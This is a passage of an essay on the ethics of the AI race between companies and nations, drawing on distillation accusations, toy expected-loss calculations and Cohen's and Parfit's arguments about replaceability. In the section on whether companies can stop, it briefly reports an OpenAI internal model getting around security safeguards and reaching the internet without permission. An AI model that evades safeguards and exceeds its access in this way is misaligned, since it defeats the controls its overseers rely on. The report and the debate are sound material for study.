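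Some of the people spreading the story stood to benefit from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page advertisement that Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, placed in The Washington Post the day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025. The advertisement, which Chinese officials could also read, said, "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War."

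*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that Amodei makes conflict more likely by emphasising hostility towards China. It appeals to the *security dilemma* from international relations, in which one country takes steps to defend itself, a second sees them as aggressive and arms in response, and the first then feels less safe than before. This is a good reason to expect such a spiral, but it does not show that Amodei's words have had any effect on the Chinese government.

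The case that China would race regardless comes mostly from its competitors. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, made this case to a Senate subcommittee in December 2025, saying that the Chinese Communist Party seeks complete dominance in the most critical technologies and is mobilising vast resources to overtake the United States (Chhabra 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). He quoted an April 2025 speech in which Xi Jinping told the party's leaders to "face up to the gap" and "firmly seize the initiative in AI". China also has strengths that an American slowdown would not remove. It produces far more science and engineering graduates than the United States, and in 2024 it added more than ten times as much electricity-generating capacity.

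Xi's speech is good evidence that China is determined to have advanced AI. It is weaker evidence about what China would do if American companies slowed down, because the gap that worries him is partly the American lead. China's leaders would talk in much the same way whether they were responding to the United States or would have raced without it.

Chinese progress seems to alarm Americans in turn. In September 2026, Liu Wei, who directs a laboratory at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, said that rapid advances in Chinese models had made the United States anxious about its lead, and that Washington was restricting Chinese companies as a result. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, reported his remarks and quoted the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who had just said that "there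 is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this". Both men had reasons to exaggerate, but they agree that one side's progress gives the other a motive to race.

A company can also alarm its rivals by telling investors its plans. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the document Anthropic filed in preparation for selling shares to the public. On his reading, the core of Anthropic's business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. He also concluded that Anthropic will not slow its progress unless the whole industry does. Any rival that reads the document the same way has a new reason to pursue recursive self-improvement and no reason to expect Anthropic to wait.

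### Giving a rival something to copy

A developer can help its rivals even if it doesn't frighten them, because they can learn from what it builds. One way they do this is *distillation*, which means training a smaller "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". It lets a company get some of the teacher's skills at much lower cost.

On September 8, 2026, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the companies had extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) since at least late 2024, sending some requests through resellers that hid who was asking. The agencies described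 distillation as the core of the companies' strategy and said it significantly shortened development and reduced costs. They said Moonshot, for example, had used data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

At least one of the dates in the accusation must be wrong. The agencies listed Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until September 2025.

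China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that the charges were groundless. Chen and Li reported that its spokesperson defended distillation as a neutral technique used by developers worldwide, including American ones. The spokesperson accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if it acted against Chinese companies. Chen and Li complained that the agencies had provided no evidence.

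However, Chinese researchers have described the practice themselves. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which AsiaOne published. In one project from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with another OpenAI model. They then further trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B model on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. A former Alibaba engineer said that a Chinese team can pay for a difficult answer once and then reuse it.

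Sources disagree about how much Chinese progress depends on copying. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

This disagreement affects the argument for racing. If the American agencies are right, Chinese companies depend heavily on American ones for their progress and would probably slow down if the American companies did. That makes it harder to argue that China will build the most advanced AI whatever the United States does. If copying is only one factor among several, Chinese companies need American models less, and that prediction is more plausible. The American accusation therefore weakens the American case for racing. Chhabra told the senators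 that distillation helps Chinese laboratories stay "right on our heels", but they might progress more slowly without American models to copy.

Even if the American agencies are right, Chinese progress would not necessarily stop. Chinese companies could still copy existing American models and spend more on their own research. But distillation can't reproduce all of the teacher model's abilities or remove the need for powerful chips. According to AsiaOne, the Shanghai researchers themselves warned that developers who rely on it too much could become dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

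American companies can fairly object that they never agreed to help. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms both restrict the use of their models' output to develop competing systems. A company is less to blame when rivals use work they took against its wishes than when they use work it gave away. But if each new American model will also improve Chinese models, a company deciding whether to build the next one has to count this among the effects, whether or not it agreed to help.

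Companies have also deliberately shared much of their technology. OpenAI built ChatGPT on the transformer design that Google had published, and many American companies now build on models that Chinese developers let anyone download. According to Chen and Li, nearly 200 American start-ups have urged their government not to cut off access to such models. Publishing can also make it easier to be cautious. Rendall and colleagues pointed out that no country benefits if a rival loses control of a superintelligent system, so each has a reason to share methods for making AI pursue the goals its designers intend.

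Chip sales raise the same issue. Anthropic's policy paper describes America's task as largely "to decide not to make it easier for the CCP to catch up". The American government has wavered, allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China under certain conditions and announcing further restrictions in November 2026. Anyone who thinks these decisions matter must also think that China's progress depends partly on what Americans do.

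### Adding another racer

People who worry about who will build AI first have repeatedly responded by starting another company. DeepMind began in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. In 2015, Altman's email about beating Google led to OpenAI. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and started xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed the call for a six-month pause. He soon said he wanted to offer a third option besides Google and the OpenAI-Microsoft partnership.

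Each new company became one of the "others" in everyone else's argument for racing, even though its founders could give reasons why it would be better than the existing ones. OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to Google, and seven years later OpenAI's chatbot made Google hurry.

The field might have become just as crowded without OpenAI and Anthropic. Rendall and colleagues cited a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. Many of the researchers who joined OpenAI and Anthropic would probably have done similar work at Google or elsewhere. But the project count is misleading because very few organisations can afford to build the most capable systems. A successful new company also brings in money as well as dividing up the available researchers. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic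 has raised $141 billion and promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. Without Anthropic, some of this money would have gone to its competitors, but probably not all of it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) defended the decision to add another AI company. He hoped to reduce the risk from the whole industry, not only from Anthropic's own models. In what he called the "Race to the Top", other companies would adopt the safety methods that Anthropic published and copy its responsible practices to compete for staff and customers. When people join Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He said that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

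This strategy assumes that Anthropic can change what its competitors do. If Amodei claims that influence for Anthropic's caution, he must also accept it for Anthropic's speed, and he does. He wrote that the strategy works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He admitted that Anthropic had handled this tension imperfectly, but he thought its record justified the strategy. He also said that the company had given up revenue or a large part of its lead several times for its mission.

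Amodei's admission is valuable evidence because he heads a leading company and the admission does not help his case. But it does not show how large the acceleration is, and his experience with job candidates cannot show whether Anthropic has increased its competitors' caution enough to make up for speeding them up.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) repeats that he expects authoritarian states to build AI even if Anthropic does not. He may be right that Anthropic has less influence on China's government than on OpenAI. But the NSA, CISA and the FBI accuse six Chinese companies of distilling Anthropic's Claude models. If the accusation is correct, some of the acceleration that Amodei describes reaches China too.

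### How much influence is enough?

A modest influence on a rival can change what we should do. Suppose there are only two developers, us and a rival, and each can race or hold back. The invented figures below are our losses, which combine the danger of catastrophe with the harm of falling behind.

| | The rival races | The rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **We race** | 8 | 4 |
| **We hold back** | 10 | 0 |

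The best outcome is that nobody races, and the worst is that only the rival does. Suppose also that the rival is 90 percent likely to race if we race, and 60 percent likely to race if we hold back. Our expected losses are then:

- if we race: 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 4 = 7.6
- if we hold back: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

We do better by holding back, even though the rival will probably race anyway. But suppose we overlook our influence and assume that the rival is 90 percent likely to race whatever we do. The expected loss from holding back then appears to be 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, which is more than the 7.6 from racing, so we race.

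This mistake is easy to make because, as long as we are racing, we only see how our rival behaves when we race. We may estimate the 90 percent quite accurately from that behaviour and still know very little about the 60 percent.

If the rival's chance of racing when we hold back is *h*, then our expected loss from holding back is 10*h*, which is less than the 7.6 from racing whenever *h* is below 0.76. So holding back can be better even if the rival would probably still race. It would be very slightly better at 75 percent, but at 80 percent racing would be better because our restraint would have too little effect on the rival.

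The threshold also depends on how likely the rival is to race when we do. If we call that chance *r*, racing costs 8*r* + 4(1 − *r*), or 4 + 4*r*, and holding back is better when

*h* < 0.4 + 0.4*r*.

If the developer's choice has no influence on the rival, *r* and *h* are equal, and holding back is better only if the rival is less than two-thirds likely to race.

These results assume that it is worse for us if the rival races alone than if we both race. Someone who cares only about avoiding a catastrophe might reverse those two figures, because a contest makes both sides hurry. Holding back would then be better no matter how likely the rival was to race. With the figures in the table, holding back is better only if it would lower the rival's chance of racing by more than 14 percentage points. Nobody has measured this effect for any real pair of developers. Google's response to ChatGPT suggests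 that companies can substantially affect when their rivals release products, but it is weaker evidence about whether one could persuade another to stop.

### "Perversely self-fulfilling"

In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, the philosophers Bradley and Saad (2025) describe a similar circularity in an imaginary case. In 2080, a company called OpenMind is leading the effort to copy human brains in software. It confines and deceives its first successful copy, Emma, to make her safe and useful. OpenMind could excuse this by saying that treating Emma well would delay its work, so that less ethical companies would get ahead and treat such minds even worse.

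Bradley and Saad replied that this excuse has "a perversely self-fulfilling character". Companies that all act on it strengthen the competition they fear, but if they all ignored it and treated their digital minds well, both the competition and the excuse would weaken. Bradley and Saad were discussing the mistreatment of digital minds, but the same reasoning applies when a company wants to excuse a shortened safety test.

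They conceded that this may not show the excuse to be unacceptable, because the ethics of technological races is difficult. Part of the difficulty is that a company like OpenMind chooses only for itself, while Bradley and Saad compared a world in which everyone acts on the excuse with one in which nobody does. In the numerical example, our restraint lowers the rival's chance of racing from 90 to 60 percent, so the rival would still probably race.

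Now suppose that one rival would race whatever the others did, so the companies could not all ignore the excuse. In the numerical example, we would lose 10 by holding back and 8 by racing, and would do better to race. Our prediction that this rival would race would not be self-fulfilling, and Bradley and Saad's objection would not apply to it.

The objection could still apply to the other developers. If five companies race because a sixth is certain to, each of the five is also responding to the other four, so the race is more intense than the sixth alone could have made it. Our racing might also make the committed rival faster. Suppose it would need four years to build a dangerous system alone, but only two if it can copy our models and point to our progress when raising money. It builds the system either way, but our racing gives everyone two years less to prepare.

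It is also hard to tell whether a rival is committed to racing while we are racing too. We would need other evidence, such as heavy spending before anyone else was ahead or continued progress while others had visibly stopped. China's 2017 plan is some evidence of this kind. But if Rendall and colleagues are right that China is not yet trying to reach superintelligence first, it is too early to say that China is committed to that race.

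Bradley and Saad also argued that OpenMind, as the front runner, has a special burden to avoid contributing to a dangerous race. What we know about real companies supports this. Rivals copy the leader's models and cite its lead as a reason to hurry, and Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field. The leader can also slow down for a while without falling behind. This burden now falls mainly on American companies.

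A leading developer may answer that it is too late, because its rivals are now committed and would carry on without it. If that is true, it has reason not to expect much from slowing down unilaterally. But it would still have to explain how its rivals became committed. By the spring of 2023, OpenAI could perhaps have said truthfully that Google would keep racing whatever OpenAI did, but Google was hurrying partly because OpenAI had released ChatGPT.

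## Is a developer excused because someone else would take its place?

Suppose a developer has no influence on its rivals. It does not alarm them, they copy nothing from it, and if it closed tomorrow they would hire its staff and win its customers. Its employees could then say, as Hinton did after he left Google, that somebody else would have done the work. The replaceability claim is strongest in this case, because no single company or engineer seems to change the result by leaving.

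### One of a band of kidnappers

Cohen answered managers who might make the same excuse by imagining a member of a large band of kidnappers, who can truthfully say that the others would hold the child without him. This man could still tell the parents, "Giving us the money is the only way you will get your child back." Cohen thought that being a dispensable part of that "us" does not justify what the man does. If one person could not justify causing a result alone, being one of many who cause it is not enough to justify taking part. Cohen allowed that the member might be less responsible than a lone kidnapper, but the member still can't say that the result has nothing to do with him.

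To apply this to AI, imagine that one company did everything the racers now do between them. It would be building systems that its own leaders thought might cause a catastrophe, at a pace that left little time for testing, and it would have no rival to cite as the reason. If that company could not justify its pace, a real racer can't justify its share merely by saying that it is one of several. The racer might still have another justification, such as making the outcome safer by taking part.

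Kidnappers are organised, while AI companies compete. Cohen expected a similar objection about the rich, who don't act as an organised group either. He replied in a footnote that they don't have to be, and cited a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

### The harmless torturers

Parfit imagines a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. In what he called the Bad Old Days, each torturer turned a switch a thousand times on a machine connected to one victim. The victim could not feel the effect of any single turn, but a thousand turns caused severe pain. The torturers then change their method, so that each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer exactly as much as before, yet no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

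Parfit thought that each torturer was acting just as wrongly as in the Bad Old Days, and he considered two explanations. One is that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice. Each torturer then adds a tiny amount of pain to each of a thousand people and so causes as much suffering as he used to inflict on one. The other is that each torturer acts wrongly because he belongs to a group that together inflicts great suffering, even if he harms nobody by himself. Parfit believed that unnoticeable harms exist, but in 1984 he preferred the second explanation because it was less controversial.

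The philosopher Jonathan Glover had already used a similar example in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975). A hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch. Before the next raid they have moral doubts, so this time each bandit takes a single bean from every villager's bowl. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, but each bowl contains exactly a hundred, so the whole village goes hungry. Glover concluded that when harm is a matter of degree, we should count a tiny contribution as a fraction of the whole harm rather than as zero.

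Much of the work on AI fits this pattern. An engineer who makes training slightly cheaper, or a company that cuts a week from its safety tests, adds a little to a danger that many others also add to. But the torturers and bandits do not refute the replaceability claim, because each of them adds something, while the claim is that we add *nothing*. It treats us as if a substitute stood behind every torturer, ready to press the button if he did not.

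Another of Parfit's cases comes closer. Two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Given what the other does, neither gunman makes any difference, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither acts wrongly. In 1984 Parfit argued that they act wrongly because together they kill him. He then had to define the group, since the man would also have lived if the two gunmen and Fred Astaire had all acted differently. He chose the smallest group whose members would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently, which excludes Astaire.

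As Petersson noted in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, this answer relied mainly on intuitions about harms that more than one act was enough to cause. Parfit himself came to doubt it. In an unfinished draft, Parfit (1988), in *What We Together Do*, argued that we never need to appeal to what a group does together and should look at the effects of single acts. If we judge only by what actually happened, neither gunman did wrong individually. But each may have done wrong given what he had reason to believe:

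- If neither knew about the other, both were attempting murder.
- If they agreed beforehand to shoot, each made it more likely that the other would, and acted wrongly by agreeing.
- If there was even a slight chance that the other would hold his fire, each should have held his own, because this could not make things worse and might have saved a life.

The replaceability claim is weaker if a developer is not certain of being replaced. A company that might stop building AI is rarely as sure that its rivals will continue as a gunman is that another will shoot when he can see the man's finger on the trigger. But the company also loses something by stopping, and Parfit recognised that this changes the case. If a party loses by being the only one to hold back, it needs to predict what the others will do.

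The draft also bears on people who speak of AI as something that is simply happening. In one of its cases, a torturer lets his nephew try the machines during a holiday. The machines are already half primed, which the uncle attributes to a flash of lightning, and the nephew presses the button. The effect on the victims is the same as if other torturers had primed the machines that morning. Parfit thought that the moral objection must therefore be the same, an argument he credited partly to Cohen. If he was right, a developer that treats its rivals as a force of nature is still responsible for whatever it adds.

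### George and the keener chemist

In the 1970s philosophers discussed replaceable workers by imagining jobs in weapons research. The best-known example is George, from Bernard Williams's "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. His health is poor, his wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that studies chemical and biological warfare. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a keener chemist who will probably make the weapons more dangerous.

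George has a better argument than Hinton because refusing would make things worse. Williams thought that utilitarians, who judge acts by how much good they do overall, would tell George to take the job, but he objected mainly to how they would reach that answer. Pomona College (2019) explained in notes for an ethics course that, for Williams, utilitarian reasoning misses why George finds the decision hard. His opposition to these weapons is one of the commitments that make him who he is. Utilitarians reply that he should also ask whether his commitments are worth having.

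Glover took the utilitarian side, though he knew that a hired killer, or a torturer for the police in apartheid South Africa, could use the same excuse, since someone else would always take the job. He still held that if an act really makes no difference, that counts in its favour. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) summarises his view more strongly, saying that such an act is not wrong. We already reason this way about good deeds. In an example of Parfit's, I can save one person's life or another person's arm, and I should save the arm if I know that someone else will save the life if I don't. Anyone who thinks that replaceability never matters has to explain why it matters in this case.

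People often answer George by asking what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover thought this question was either redundant or dangerous to rely on. If we describe George's choice fully, the question becomes what would happen if every chemist took such a job whenever an equally qualified one would otherwise take it, and the weapons would get made either way. If we leave out what other people will do, we may do great harm. For example, a country that ignored how other countries would react might disarm alone and be destroyed.

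Glover preferred to look for effects of the scientist's choice that the excuse leaves out. A scientist who turns down the weapons job could do useful research instead, while whoever takes it would probably not have chosen a job for its usefulness. Refusing on principle may also make such work slightly less respectable. If the scientist accepts, the rejected candidates will complain about the shortage of posts, which does nothing to discredit the research. He might accept and work as slowly as he can without being fired, but Glover warned that deceiving an employer every day may make it hard to stay honest elsewhere.

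Small effects can also grow through what Glover called spirals, as when people sell a currency and others lose confidence and sell too. Resignations from AI companies might spread in the same way if each made the next one easier, though Glover admitted that we often can't tell where a spiral will begin. He also accepted that for an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects, the balance might favour taking the job. A refusal by Bertrand Russell could have mattered enormously, but most people attract much less attention. Few engineers can expect their resignation to be front-page news, as Hinton's was.

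### Permission, blame and role

People disagree about George partly because they treat three questions as one: whether he may take the job, how much he is to blame if he does, and whether he should look for different work.

Replacement matters most to whether George may take the job. If the weapons will be no worse with him than without him, a consequentialist has little reason to forbid it. Others think some acts are wrong whoever else would do them. Glover named this view after the Russian writer Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that the lie may come into the world, but not through him. Glover objected that other people usually suffer when we refuse to take part. In George's case, those people would be the victims of weapons made by the keener chemist who took the job instead.

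Blame depends much more on motives. George wants to support his family and hold back the research, so he deserves less blame than his more eager rival would, even if they produced identical weapons. But he doesn't escape blame just because others are involved. Parfit warned against treating blame as a fixed quantity to be divided, and thought that two murderers don't each deserve half the blame of one. Musk said that he would rather be a participant in AI than a spectator. Musk could not excuse that preference by appealing to George's motives, even if his company made no difference to the pace of AI.

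We can also admire people who choose badly. In another of Williams's cases, soldiers are about to shoot twenty prisoners but will release nineteen if a visitor, Jim, shoots one himself. Glover thought Jim should do it. If Jim refused because he couldn't bring himself to shoot, Glover would think he had a fine trait with too much power over him. Glover was much less sympathetic to a Jim who had read Williams and refused in order to preserve his own integrity. An engineer who resigns from an AI company may likewise deserve admiration whether or not resigning did any good.

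Even if it is permissible for an engineer to stay in her job, and nobody should blame her for staying, she might do more good elsewhere. To find out, we have to compare what her old employer would lose with what her new one would gain. Being easy to replace can be a reason to leave, because it makes the loss smaller. Suppose her replacement would be 95 percent as productive. If she leaves, her company loses only 5 percent of her work, while a government testing team that could not otherwise fill its post gains all of it.

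A developer can have a reason to stay if her successor would be less careful. Similarly, a kidnapper might have a good reason not to walk out if he knows a crueller man would then guard the child, but he would have an even better reason to let the child out. Someone who stays at an AI company for the sake of safety should therefore be able to say what they do there that their replacement would not.

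### When "anyway" means "some months later"

If a developer stops, others may also need time to take its place. The best evidence on this comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many of the strongest are Chinese. Several researchers have estimated how long open-weight models take to match the best closed models, which companies keep on their own computers.

*Open-weight models*, a collection of such estimates by the research group Epoch AI, put the average gap in overall ability at about three months in October 2025 and four months from January to May 2026. Four months is roughly the difference Epoch AI measured between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap can be wider for particular skills, and in October 2026 the group estimated that it was six to seven months for cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison using 17 benchmarks, found a gap of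 four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with secret questions. Developers can't train their models on questions they have never seen, so the longer estimate may be more accurate.

All of these figures compare the followers with the leading companies as a group. If only one leader stopped, another might take its place within weeks. If they all stopped, the followers would need roughly the measured time to reach the leaders' current level. If the followers could then match the leaders' former pace, each new level of ability would arrive perhaps three to ten months later than otherwise. The delay would be longer if the followers had depended on copying the leaders, and shorter if they could hire the leaders' staff and buy their chips.

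A delay of a few months can be useful in cybersecurity. Firefox's programmers sometimes publish the fix for a security flaw before users receive the update. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could use these fixes to work out how to attack browsers that hadn't received them yet. It produced working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. If models with this skill had arrived six months later, browser makers would have had six more months to shorten the wait between publishing a fix and delivering it.

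Nobody knows how many lives a delay in more dangerous systems would save, but an invented example shows how to estimate it. Suppose that a new system has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster that kills a million people, and that each month of preparation lowers this chance by a quarter of a percentage point. A four-month delay lowers it to 9 percent and saves 10,000 lives on average. An engineer whose resignation delays the system by one day saves about 83 lives on average. That day lowers the chance of disaster by only about 1 in 12,000, but Parfit argued that "when the stakes are very high, no chance, however small, should be ignored". He was thinking partly of engineers who design nuclear reactors.

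A less careful successor could cancel the benefit of the delay. If its system would start with a 12 percent chance of disaster, the four-month delay would lower this only to 11 percent, which is worse than the original 10 percent. To use this as a reason to stay, the developer needs evidence for the better-us claim. A more careful successor would strengthen the case for leaving.

Delay also postpones whatever good the system would do. In the first example, each month of waiting saves 2,500 lives on average. If the system would save more people than that each month, perhaps by speeding up medical research, waiting would lead to more deaths than it prevented. The extra time also helps only if someone uses it to prepare.

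## Can a racer justify racing to the people it puts at risk?

Most of the people advanced AI might harm have no part in building it. They can't slow it down by resigning, and nobody asked whether they would accept the risk. A company that wants them to put up with that risk owes them a reason, and Cohen's test can show whether the race argument gives them one. No published work seems to apply the test to AI racing by name, so this section draws directly on Cohen's lectures.

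### What a company asks a citizen to accept

The race argument normally ends with what the company should do. When a company makes the argument to a citizen, it also wants something from him, such as his patience or his vote against strict rules. Its own racing then becomes one of the premises:

1. If advanced AI is coming anyway, you are safer if a careful company builds it first.
2. It is coming anyway, because we and our rivals will all keep building it quickly.
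3. Therefore you should accept the risk that we add by building it quickly.

If a newspaper columnist wrote the same thing with "they" in place of "we", a reader could ask the columnist only for evidence, but the citizen can ask the company why it will race.

The company might leave itself out of the second line and say only that its rivals will keep building. But the citizen can still ask his question, because the company is asking him to accept a risk that it chooses to add.

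Cohen noticed that the incentive argument is most persuasive when the poor are very badly off, which is also when the rich have the most to justify. Similarly, the more dangerous AI is, the more a citizen should want a careful company to lead the race, and the more that company needs to justify adding to the danger.

A reason can also sound bad without being bad. Cohen described an American advertisement from 1943 that invited readers to write to a prisoner of war and explain why they hadn't bought their share of war bonds. A threadbare overcoat might seem a good enough excuse, but it would be embarrassing to offer it to "Joe", who may be shivering in a cell. A company's need to satisfy its investors might sound just as feeble to a parent who fears for her children. But Cohen's objection to the incentive argument was about whether the speaker has any answer at all, not whether the answer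 is embarrassing to give. AI companies have several possible answers.

### "We can't stop"

A company that really can't stop isn't choosing to race, so it has nothing to justify. Cohen would have said the same of managers who couldn't work as hard at a higher tax rate.

Recent events make this hard to claim. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September 2026, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. In a post about pacing its work, OpenAI said that its largest planned run of one kind of training remained on hold while smaller runs continued, and that this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products".

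Anthropic has also held some work back. On November 30 Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, from November until at least January. It would wait longer if its safety and security work was not far enough along by then (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*, 2026). Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). These cases show that both companies can stop expensive work for weeks without a law that makes them, though not that either could give up the race altogether.

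A company might answer that it has no choice because it has promised growth to investors and vast sums to computing suppliers. Cohen dismissed a similar plea from the managers because habits can change, but contracts are harder to change, so the comparison fails. A company may be unable to stop next year without going bankrupt. But the citizen can ask why it signed those contracts when it already thought the technology was dangerous.

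In his November essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Only "infeasible" is about inability, and it applies to developers worldwide rather than Anthropic alone. Calling a pause undesirable makes the inability much less important, because someone who can't stop but also doesn't want to must still explain why he doesn't want to.

Amodei did explain, writing that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that it is possible to build it safely. The last two reasons go beyond what Cohen would call naked use of the race argument, because they would matter even if Anthropic had no rivals. In his September essay, Amodei mentioned that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A citizen with a sick parent may find that a very good reason to build AI, but it is not yet a reason to build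 it at the speed that rivals set. Amodei called building it too fast "reckless" in the same essay.

### "Stopping alone would ruin us and help nobody"

This answer resembles Cohen's special-burden case, in which the surgeon would end up worse off than the person asking. The owners and staff of AI companies could rarely tell an ordinary citizen that they would end up worse off than him. Karpf (2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*) writes that he keeps seeing Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and that its competitors attract top engineers with eight- or nine-figure salaries. If such a company closed, its staff might lose valuable shares and years of work, but most would still be better off than the people they had endangered.

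The surgeon also has an easier case to make. When she cuts her hours, she withholds some help. A racing company puts other people in danger to avoid a loss to itself, and most of us think that is harder to justify than declining to help.

The second half of the answer, that stopping alone would help nobody, repeats the replaceability claim and leaves out what others can do with even a few months' delay. The first half is also too strong for a short delay. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, noted Amodei's remark that six weeks matters in so close a race, since the gap between American laboratories seldom exceeds a few months and China usually trails them by a year at most. Yet on the morning of the announcement Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent, at $98.85, after falling below their initial price of $83 the week before. Investors did not treat this delay as ruinous, though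 one morning's trading is weak evidence of what it will cost in the long run.

If slowing down would hurt a company but not ruin it, the question is how much the company may favour itself. Cohen imagined a doctor who could earn £40,000 in a hospital post, although about £15,000 would cover what she needed to do the job and any special burden it involved. She says that she cares about the poor but need not devote her whole life to them. Cohen did not deny that people may put themselves first to some extent, but he thought she could not take the full salary and also claim to be wholeheartedly committed to making the worst off as well off as possible.

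Anthropic's new waiting period is a compromise of this sort. Amodei recommends that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, so that AI systems do not improve each other faster than people can follow. Anthropic has adopted a wait of 14 days. The Straits Times attributed the difference to pressure from investors to keep pace. Anthropic may be right that it can't wait 60 days while its rivals don't wait at all. But then it is putting safety first only up to the point where it would fall too far behind, and a citizen can ask how the company chose that point.

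### "You would do the same in our place"

Cohen thought this would not justify the managers' conduct even if it were true, and he added another reply in a footnote. If a white South African told an opponent of apartheid that she would see things differently in his position, she could answer, "Quite: I'm sure it does blind one's vision." An executive whose fortune depends on an AI company should at least consider whether his position has distorted his judgment.

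People in that position do not all make the same choice, either. Jacob Coxon, for example, resigned from Anthropic. People who would refuse to race seldom start AI companies, and those who change their minds tend to leave, so agreement among the remaining executives is poor evidence of what a citizen would do.

Cohen's managers appealed to a self-interest that anybody would feel. An AI company may instead mean, "If you believed what we believe about China and about our safety work, you would agree with us." This answer is better because the citizen has to weigh reasons instead of imagining temptations. But it also makes the company's position irrelevant. The reasons are as good or bad for the citizen as they are for the company, and he can examine the evidence for them from his own position.

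### "It is going to happen"

Later in his lectures, Cohen distinguished inequalities that are necessary whatever anybody intends from those that are necessary only because of what some people intend. He thought that the further back we trace the causes of a situation, the more often we find that someone's choice ruled out an alternative. "Inevitable" is ambiguous in the same way. It can describe an eclipse, which will happen whatever anyone decides, or the arrival of superintelligence, which will happen only if thousands of people keep working on it.

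Karpf insisted that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable. He thinks technologies develop in whatever direction makes money, and that regulation changes which directions are profitable. Amodei agrees at least in part. In November he rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice", and wrote that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. If he tells a citizen this, he can't also tell them that the pace at which builders work is inevitable.

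People can regret the race while hiding their own part in it. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he hoped the industry would slow down, while OpenAI was describing how AI had sped up its own work. When Altman voiced similar worries in November, Landymore (2026) remarked in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, "If only there was someone who could do something about ..." Cohen described this kind of behavior in a crowd of people who complain that the city doesn't clean its streets while they toss their own burger boxes into the gutter.

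The joke is a little unfair to Altman, who controls only OpenAI's pace and had already delayed some of its training. A racer differs from Cohen's kidnapper here, because much of what the racer calls inevitable really is beyond its control. An honest company would predict what its rivals will do, and separately announce what it will do itself and explain why.

Citizens themselves sometimes overlook the fact that the company has a choice. Cohen imagined parents who discuss the ransom with the kidnapper as if it were a hospital bill, remarking that £5,000 is a lot of money but less than they paid to have Sally's adenoids out. A politician makes the same mistake by asking only how the country should adapt to whatever the companies build next.

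### "We would slow down if the others did"

A racer's best answer is conditional restraint. A company that gives this answer admits that racing is dangerous and that it has a choice, and it explains its choice by something it doesn't control. The kidnapper could get everything he claims to want for the child by letting the child go today, whereas the company says it can't get the slower race it wants by slowing down alone.

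Cohen's lectures give this answer some support. When he considered how hard it would be for a talented person to live on a modest salary, he assumed that her peers accepted modest salaries too, because he was describing an equal society and not "a population of talented people each of whom is a unique moral hero". He did not ask her to accept a modest salary while they earned far more. By the same reasoning, we might ask AI companies to behave well in an industry that behaves well, without expecting any of them to do so alone.

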